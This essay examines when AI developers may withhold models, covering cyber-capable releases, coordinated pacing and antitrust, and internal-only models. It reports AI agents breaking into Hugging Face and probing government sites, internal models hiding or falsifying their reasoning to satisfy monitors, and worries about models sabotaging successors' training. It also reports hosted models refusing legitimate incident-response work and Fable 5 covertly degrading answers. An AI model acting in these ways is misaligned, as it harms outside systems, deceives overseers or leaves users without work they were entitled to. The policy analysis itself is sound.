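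The clearest match came in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. It was the first open model AISI had seen reach that level. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had even tried to make the model worse at hacking by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights.

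Attackers who wanted a model that no company monitored had to wait between five and seven months, depending on the test. Law-abiding defenders could use GPT-5.5 within weeks and Fable 5 within about two months. Judging by these dates, Anthropic's restriction probably delayed ordinary criminals more than ordinary defenders, which is closer to Commey's counterexample than to the case that worried him. This comparison does not cover state agencies that have their own laboratories or are good at stealing models.

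They also overstate how useful the hosted models are to defenders, because those models can refuse the work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company's response team wanted to use AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commey recounts that the team first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Nobody knows how often this happens. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own ready for work that hosted models reject, but it didn't ask companies to drop their safeguards.

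### What Glasswing's partners did with the time

A head start is only useful to defenders who finish something before it ends. In Commey's model, chosen defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, and they succeed if they do so before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly at time τ. The chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)],

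where λ is the attackers' rate. Suppose μ is 0.5, so that deployment takes two years on average, and λ is 4, so that attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds only about 11 percent of the time. Making the window longer would hardly help, because even an endless one would succeed in only one case in nine. With Commey's own starting values, by contrast, a one-year window would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

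The partners in Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them, though in some places the fixing also went well. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of patches in a release.

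Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By May 22, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had patched 75. By early June, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities, and maintainers had fixed 97. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

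In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold them, since security researchers usually keep a flaw quiet for 90 days to give people time to fix it. But the numbers were still hard to check after five months, when the security company VulnCheck couldn't reconcile the entries in Anthropic's public ledger with the 421 findings that Anthropic said maintainers had fixed.

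A fix also protects users only once they install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

Commey's formula shows how much this last step matters. Suppose sophisticated attackers need five months on average to find a substitute, roughly the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and no public release gives them one sooner. Defenders who need two weeks to protect users after getting the model would finish before the attackers about 92 percent of the time, while those who need six months would do so about 45 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because one observed gap is a poor guide to an average, but both kinds of defender exist.

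The shortage of people to write patches also meant that some organizations outside Glasswing lost less than others. If everyone had been able to use Mythos Preview in April, many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software would have received even more reports that they had no time to read. The restriction delayed companies that repair their own code, which had more to gain from access. Some of Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the public model Claude Opus 4.7, and a stronger model would presumably have found them more.

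Despite their head start, defenders had not finished fixing vulnerabilities by autumn. In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. He returned to the question on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". He largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because a disclosed flaw may be one that a defender has just found and fixed.

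### The cryptography findings

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of the cryptography behind internet security is weaker than people had thought. Researchers at each company had discovered this while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses come from the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start and no software patch would fix them. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

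Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also added safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Secrecy makes more sense here than it did for Mythos Preview, because defenders don't need what the companies are withholding. A hospital can replace an old encryption method without knowing how someone would break it, but it has to know about a flaw to repair it. Publishing the attack would therefore help attackers far more than defenders. But without the details, defenders can't judge for themselves how serious the weaknesses are, so they have to decide largely on trust how much to spend on replacing old encryption quickly.

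The secret may not last long. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within a few months, and they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs." They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. Most hospitals have fewer engineers and will take longer. If foreign laboratories are as close behind in mathematics as they are in hacking, many organizations will still be using the old methods when somebody else finds the same weaknesses.

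The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that companies should be careful about disclosing such mathematical discoveries but should not slow the search for them. She writes that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". Slowing legitimate research would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries, while defenders learned about them later. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her reasoning is standard in cryptography, where people trust a method because many experts have tried and failed to break it.

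Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval on December 5. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, relayed reports from Axios and Reuters that the two companies and Google had paused their cryptography research after the Trump administration asked them to. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

That fear partly answers Goldwasser, because a discovery can't be stolen before it is made. But a pause closes only one of the routes in Commey's model. A foreign laboratory can continue its own research while American banks and hospitals may not learn which other methods they need to replace. Keeping the existing findings secret mainly delays attackers, but stopping the search could easily delay defenders more than attackers.

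### When only the defenders are waiting

Withholding a model burdens people who never agreed to go without it. A developer's best answer is usually that the burden protects somebody, because the hospital's technicians are waiting so that criminals have to wait too. If the criminals already have a substitute, the developer can't give that answer, because the restriction burdens the technicians without protecting anyone.

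Commey considers a case in which a hostile state already has an adequate substitute for the model. Restricting the model doesn't hinder that state, so it is worth doing only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. If it prevents neither, it delays only defenders.

Such a restriction is unjustified but not necessarily illegitimate. An elected council that imposes a useless curfew has made a mistake within its powers. But nobody gave a developer such powers, so when it restricts a model to protect the public, its claim to decide depends heavily on whether the restriction protects anyone. A strong believer in property rights will reply that a company may keep its model for any reason or none. That position is consistent, but a company that relies on it should stop calling the restriction a safety measure.

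Developers are also badly placed to notice when withholding a model no longer provides protection. Controlled access brings in subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent whether or not it still delays any attacker. Commey concludes that a company may restrict access more than is good for society when it collects this income and others bear the loss of defense. A company can also release too much, for example by publishing weights to establish its model as a standard while others bear the harm from misuse.

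A restriction can also stop serving the good purpose it started with. In April 2026 no open model could do what Mythos Preview did, so keeping it from the public probably slowed some attackers. By November anyone with enough chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro. After that, denying a hospital's technicians the same level of skill would do little to hinder a capable attacker. It might still hinder beginners looking for a target, but a company can distinguish the technicians from them by checking who they are. By May Anthropic had already begun running such checks for security professionals who wanted to use its public models with fewer safeguards.

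## When one company's refusal binds everyone

Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public, but it couldn't stop other companies from releasing similar models, because a developer that withholds a model decides only what happens to its own. When a developer publishes weights, it decides for everyone, including rivals that thought the same skills too dangerous to publish.

People who go without a model have a much stronger complaint if they can't get anything similar elsewhere. One company's refusal doesn't usually put them in that position, but it sometimes does, and companies could do so deliberately by agreement.

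### Five developers and a 10 percent chance of error

Suppose five developers could each release a model with the same dangerous skill, and that a release would do more harm than good. Each developer tests carefully and wants what is best for the public, but has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the release is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten developers it would be 65 percent.

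*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse, which *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes as the risk that auction winners have paid too much. Just as the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, the developer that releases a dangerous model is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. This can happen even if no one involved is greedy or biased.

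In the general version, a project has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with some random error. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that somebody goes ahead with a harmful project is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that chance is 16 percent for one person and 58 percent for five. If V is −2, the chance for five people is only 11 percent, because someone would have to make a larger error to miss the greater harm.

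The curse also works in reverse. If any one of five developers could veto a release, and each had a 10 percent chance of mistaking a good release for a harmful one, they would block 41 percent of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. They describe it as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". A majority vote would avoid most of both kinds of error:

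| Rule for five developers | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Normally, any developer may release a model without the others' agreement. One overcautious company therefore does little lasting damage, because the public misses out on a good model only if the other four companies make the same mistake. This partly answers accelerationists who think developers are biased toward caution.

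But real developers don't make mistakes independently, because they run similar tests, hire one another's staff and fear the same bad publicity. If all five always made the same mistake at the same time, the chance of error would be 10 percent under every rule, and having more companies would neither add danger nor protect anyone from too much caution. Real developers presumably fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

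Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to a vote or require a wider margin of safety. In one worked example, someone who could otherwise act on any estimated value above zero should wait for an estimate above 0.54 if one other person could also act, and above 1 if three others could.

A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that history offers some support for this view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people wrongly assume the curse affects everyone, however they reason. A developer that allows for the curse is less likely to fall victim to it, but it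 also earns money from a release, which gives it a reason to allow too little.

### A long lead, or rivals that follow

A refusal does bind everyone while the company has no competitor. Its decision then works like a veto, because nobody else can make the release even if they think it wise. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Mythos Preview fits that description, since similar models reached the public within weeks to months.

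Such short leads make most refusals temporary, whether or not the company wants them to be. That could change if AI takes over most of the work of building its successors. A company three months ahead might then widen its lead, and its refusals could bind people for years.

A refusal can also spread because rivals copy it. Amodei counts on this and calls it the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

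In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz likes this method but worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic is best able to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead, but staying ahead also makes them race harder.

The training pauses of August 2026 looked like companies following each other. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had paused some of its own for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build a way to slow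 development if necessary.

The letter may have helped, but each company had also just discovered that its own models had broken into real computer systems. Each therefore had a reason to pause regardless of what the other did, and the two pauses may well have overlapped, so the pauses are weak evidence that one company's restraint causes another's.

There is better evidence against relying on imitation. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, later explained that his company had dropped an earlier commitment to pause because it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic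 no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

### What companies did, agreed and proposed in 2026

By the end of August, Anthropic was distinguishing pacing within a company from pacing across the field. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first as putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and the second as setting up processes that stop competition from eroding safety, which requires companies and government to coordinate. Nearly all the pacing that companies did in 2026 was of the first kind.

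In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the pause had lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems against escapes and to extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reported Altman as saying that new models would still come soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI paused again in September after its agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

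Anthropic's August pause covered the higher-risk parts of its reinforcement learning. The delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was more deliberate. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. No rival had to agree to the delay or to the 14-day wait he announced with it, and none had promised to do the same.

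Outsiders can't easily check such restraint. Liu reports that some commenters wondered whether companies would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that were simply going badly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good start but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

Companies agreed on much less together than each did on its own. Amodei published his first pacing essay at 10 a.m. on September 12. Within about an hour Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". Altman wrote at 12:30 that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that it was not yet clear whether they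 agreed on what "slow" meant.

Altman's one fairly specific promise was to copy a commitment Amodei had made for Anthropic, to give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is a good example of a company following a rival's lead, but the promise covers who may observe training and doesn't limit how fast it goes.

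The limits themselves were only proposals. Amodei's September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company takes in outside evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do alone. Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
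3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In his view, the most feasible international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

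In November he proposed that American law handle much of this. He named five principles for a bill: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and general pacing of frontier development. States could mostly go further, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The liability provision addresses one of Sacks's complaints, that an approval process would override product liability.

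### Why an agreement to slow down is legally riskier

A baker can decide to close on Mondays without legal advice, but if all the bakers in town agree to do so, they probably need it, because their customers can no longer go to another shop. American competition law treats AI developers in much the same way. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, but a company that pauses on its own has made no agreement.

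Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. An agreement between companies to stop developing and releasing models could fall into that category even if their only motive was safety.

Felstead illustrates the difficulty with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model, and other developers stop work on similar ones until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but much greater if the companies sign a formal agreement. A version in which each company separately hires the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test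 still reduces another's output. The features that would make the scheme work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a court would need to find an illegal agreement.

A safety defense might not help even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. A friendly federal administration couldn't remove that risk, because state attorneys general can also sue.

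In his September plan, Amodei said that some of the most useful forms of coordination for pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company may invite evaluators, delay a model or turn down a customer without asking its competitors, but it can't promise them without antitrust risk that it will train more slowly if they do the same.

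The government has two main ways to help. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in February 2026 into how to treat collaboration between competitors, and could say they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University told the agencies that the important question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. That test helps companies that want to share safety research, but it would be harder for a slowdown to pass, because a slowdown restricts output on purpose. Felstead's cleaner solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of danger, because companies wouldn't be conspiring if they were obeying a law.

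If all the frontier companies copied Anthropic's six-week delay without discussing it, they would probably break no law, because the legal test is whether they agreed to it. But customers care about whether they have an alternative, and they would wait just as long as under a signed agreement.

### The objection at full strength

Coordinated pacing removes the main reason for tolerating private decisions to withhold AI, which is that people can turn to a competitor. When one company delays a model, cancer patients lose relatively little if researchers can do nearly the same work with a rival's. If every leading company waited together, patients would lose that protection, and they still wouldn't have consented to the delay.

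The comparison with a careful carmaker doesn't help either. One manufacturer may cancel a model for any reason, but if all of them agreed to sell no new cars for a year, nobody would call that a private matter, because they would have decided how the whole country traveled.

They would also have selfish reasons to agree, since a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve the leaders' positions and save them a great deal of money. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a version of this complaint about Amodei's calls for regulation, and Karpf makes it about his plan for pacing. A good plan can benefit the person who proposes it, but that person shouldn't decide whether it is good.

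A badly designed agreement could also reverse the unilateralist's curse, so that one company's mistaken caution stops everyone. Suppose five companies adopt the scheme in which one failed test stops work on all similar models, and each company's test has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm. In 41 percent of testing rounds, at least one false alarm would stop this work at all five companies. Work could resume after an investigation, so the mistake would mean a delay rather than a ban, but the people waiting would have no other supplier in the meantime.

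### The reply from the race

Defenders of coordination answer that restraint by one company alone mostly doesn't work. In a simple example, two companies each rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 4. If both slow down, each gets 3, because they stay level and the world is safer. If both race, each gets 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

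The company that slows down alone also does little for the public, because its rival carries on. In a June essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. It said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Only an agreement or a law can get both companies to 3.

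This is a serious reply, because the race also binds people who had no say in it. Someone who would rather have safer AI a year later can't buy it from any company, just as a cancer patient under a joint pause can't buy faster AI. If competition forces every developer to go faster than it thinks wise, nobody has really chosen the speed, and the public can't change it by complaining to one company at a time. Amodei adds that pacing would give society time to deliberate about how to use AI.

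The example with two companies leaves out everyone else, though. Two airlines that agreed to double their fares could draw up the same table, since each would do best by undercutting the other, but both would be better off if neither did. Courts forbid such agreements because the airlines' gain comes from the passengers. Defenders of pacing therefore have to show that slowing down is better for the public as well as for the companies, and they can't show that from the companies' scores.

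An argument that somebody should end the race could justify a pause without showing that the racers are entitled to set its terms. Anthropic's essay says that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and whoever adjudicates would decide for everyone when the benefits may resume.

Bostrom and colleagues met a similar problem when they proposed majority votes. They mainly considered votes among the people able to carry out a project, partly because those people are easy to identify. But they saw that such a vote could be unfair. Two of the three people able to carry out a project might favor it while nearly all of the millions affected oppose it. The vote would also exclude anyone who never acquired the means to carry out the project because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote on pacing among frontier developers would have both faults, since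 every voter would be an organization that chose to build frontier AI.

A more encouraging precedent dates from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for restarting the work. The scientists hadn't asked the public either, but they stopped for less than a year, openly and for a stated purpose. They also had no paying customers waiting. A short pause by AI companies on similar terms would be easier to accept than an open-ended one, though it would still need some protection from competition law.

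Foreign competition limits how long an American agreement could bind anyone. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead after that. The lead also determines how long users would lack a substitute, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models. If the lead is six months, a two-year American slowdown would leave users without an alternative for perhaps the first six months and American companies behind for the rest. Binding users for longer would require an agreement between governments, which no company can make.

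A law passed by Congress would deal with most of the legal problem and much of the legitimacy problem, at least for Americans. Voters could change its terms, and developers that broke it would answer to the government rather than to their competitors. Amodei and the employees who signed the August letter seem to accept this, since both asked for government involvement.

The case is harder when a government considers a slowdown and refuses, as President Trump did in September. Anthropic could still legitimately delay its own model, as it did in November, because users could go to OpenAI or Google. If all three had secretly agreed to wait, they would have overruled an elected government on a matter affecting everyone, and nobody would have been free to disagree by building the model anyway.

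## Models withheld from the public but used inside the company

A company seems to need little authority to delay a model on its own, because it is only declining to do something, though this reason seems weaker if its staff use the model in the meantime. Suppose a carmaker decides that a car's brakes are too unreliable to sell but lets its staff drive the car to work. Pedestrians near the factory are in as much danger as if a customer were driving, and few people would say the company had held the car back.

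Anthropic has disclosed at least one model that it uses but doesn't sell. In an August 2026 risk report, it described Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release the model, but that staff used it "heavily" for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. According to SiliconANGLE, the data included AI training material.

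Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to sell, so it didn't necessarily think Model 2 was too dangerous for the public. But it raised its risk estimate for misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

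Models that the public can't use have already harmed outsiders. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and SiliconANGLE reports that an unreleased Anthropic model carried out one of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to that risk and couldn't have called off the test. Its complaint is therefore the original objection to release, that a private company exposed it to danger, rather than the objection to withholding, that it missed out. Some of this risk is hard to avoid because a company has to run a model to find out whether it is safe, but the company also chooses whether to use the model for everyday work or to build the next one.

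The gap between internal and public models used to be small. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what people could use for free, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that in November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described debates inside the companies, where many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The public does get some results from such models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented.

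### Patel's 90-day rule

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks internal use is the more dangerous choice. His main concern in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

A company might withhold a model because it doesn't trust its safeguards to stop a user from tricking the model into helping with a biological weapon. Patel thinks the same model could do more harm inside the company, and compares keeping it for internal research to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. The model could corrupt the training data for its successor, or leave gaps in the test environments through which later models could escape. The successor would have all the abilities that worried the company, plus new ones.

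Amodei had proposed a legal waiting period before a developer may use a new model to build a better one. Patel would require the developer to have the model on public release during the wait, for at least 90 days. He allows some exceptions:

- A company may first take the time it needs to make the model honest and to build safeguards against misuse, and it needn't release every model it trains.
- The public version may refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use it to improve their own models during the wait.
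- The company may use a less restricted version internally, as long as a guarded version is public. Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research if Fable was also available.

The rule would have slowed Anthropic considerably in 2026. If Fable 5, released on June 9, counted as the public version, Anthropic could not have used Mythos-class models to build their successors until September 7, more than six months after its staff first had one. It could not have used Model 2 for that purpose at all.

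Patel expects companies to release less and less without such a rule. A public release requires filters, interfaces, legal work and arrangements with cloud companies, which take time from the race to build the next model. A model can also be good at AI research without being able to design presentations. If new models begin to replace whole groups of workers, each release could provoke a public reaction that a company can avoid by keeping its best model to itself.

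He supports this with a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which estimated that about a third of all Claude use was Anthropic's own, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. The fund also estimated that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude took up more than 70 percent of the company's computing power. These are an investor's unaudited estimates, but if they are even roughly right, Anthropic already uses less than half of its computing power to serve customers.

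### Misuse by strangers and failure inside the company

Patel argues that before a company lets a model build its successor, it must solve at least the problems it would have to solve before a public release. This argument is strong for models that lie or exceed their instructions. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of such behavior, so it would have trouble answering Patel's argument if it then used the model to help build a later one.

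The argument is weaker for a model that does exactly what people tell it. An obedient model with expert knowledge of viruses would be extremely dangerous in public, but fairly safe with fifty vetted researchers who only wanted help with their code. Hospitals similarly lock morphine away from visitors but use it on the wards every day. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what criminals might do with it, so it could trust its own staff with the model without contradicting itself.

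A company needs good monitoring in both cases, as Patel would reply, but the monitoring has to look for different things. A filter against biological weapons mostly has to detect dangerous requests from people, while a monitor against sabotage has to detect when the model itself is doing something wrong. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy monitors. This makes internal use more worrying, but a better filter on the public's questions wouldn't fix it.

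In principle, a company can also watch internal use more closely than public use. It knows who its employees are, can record everything they do with a model and can cut off access at once. In practice, Anthropic has sometimes watched internal use less closely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company did not run its bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The contractors weren't anonymous, so the danger may have been small, but the public product had a protection that this private use lacked. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company also disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

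Another objection is that Patel's rule would spread dangerous abilities. Rivals can train cheaper models on a public model's answers, and some users will find ways past its safeguards. The rule would also give companies a new reason to hurry. Each week spent on safeguards would delay the start of the 90 days, and so delay the company's use of the model to build the next one. Patel lets companies take that time, but a company that fears falling behind its rivals might decide too soon that its safeguards are good enough.

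It is also unclear how much people would learn from the 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of Patel's essay very convincing, but doubted that a release without trouble would be good evidence that a model was safe for self-improvement. Patel's exceptions strengthen this doubt. If the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, its users will never see how it behaves when it does that work. Anthropic would learn little from three months of trouble-free use on spreadsheets and homework about whether the model would tamper with its successor's training.

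Someone would also have to define what counts as helping to build a successor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase as of May 2026. A rule could clearly cover the code that trains the next model, but it might be harder to say whether it covers a repair to the system that stores the training data.

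These objections count against compulsory release more than against Patel's main point. A company that doesn't trust a model with the public should have to explain why it trusts the same model with its most consequential work. Anthropic could reasonably answer that releasing Mythos Preview would give criminals access to it. But if a model deceives its testers, the company would need much better evidence that it could control the model internally. Outside inspectors could check that evidence without a public release.

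### What researchers expected companies to do

Before the restrictions of 2026, many AI researchers expected companies to keep such models for internal use. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

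Twenty of them gave a clear answer about whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six expected something in between or thought it would depend on the company or on government. Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. That description is broader, which may partly explain the higher share.

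The most common reason for expecting secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to speed up its competitors. Limited computing power came up in 10, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own research. One former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Security, including the fear that others would copy the model, came up in only six.

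In 10 interviews, people argued that companies might not keep their models secret because they need revenue and investment. A startup founder said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and thought people overrated the chance that they would keep models secret. People in seven interviews said government might step in, and people in four said companies know little about most fields outside AI, so they could earn more by selling their models to people who know those fields.

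The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found 10 of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One author alone devised the categories for the reasons. The researchers interviewed were predicting what companies would do, which is weak evidence of why Anthropic or OpenAI later withheld a particular model. But if so many people in the field expected competition to lead to secrecy, it is reasonable for the public to ask whether competition played a part when a company cites safety.

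### Fable 5's hidden limits

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with developing frontier language models. The affected requests included ones about designing AI chips and the large systems that train models, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. When a user asked about biology or hacking, Fable 5 openly handed the request to a weaker model. For AI development, Anthropic would instead reword the request, steer the model's internal activity or slightly adjust its parameters, and the user would see only a worse answer.

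Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it said the limits were a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

A hidden limit is worse for the user than an open refusal. A researcher who is refused can try another company's model, but one who unknowingly gets poor code may spend a week on it and then abandon a good idea because it seems not to work. If the filter flagged her by mistake, she wouldn't know to complain.

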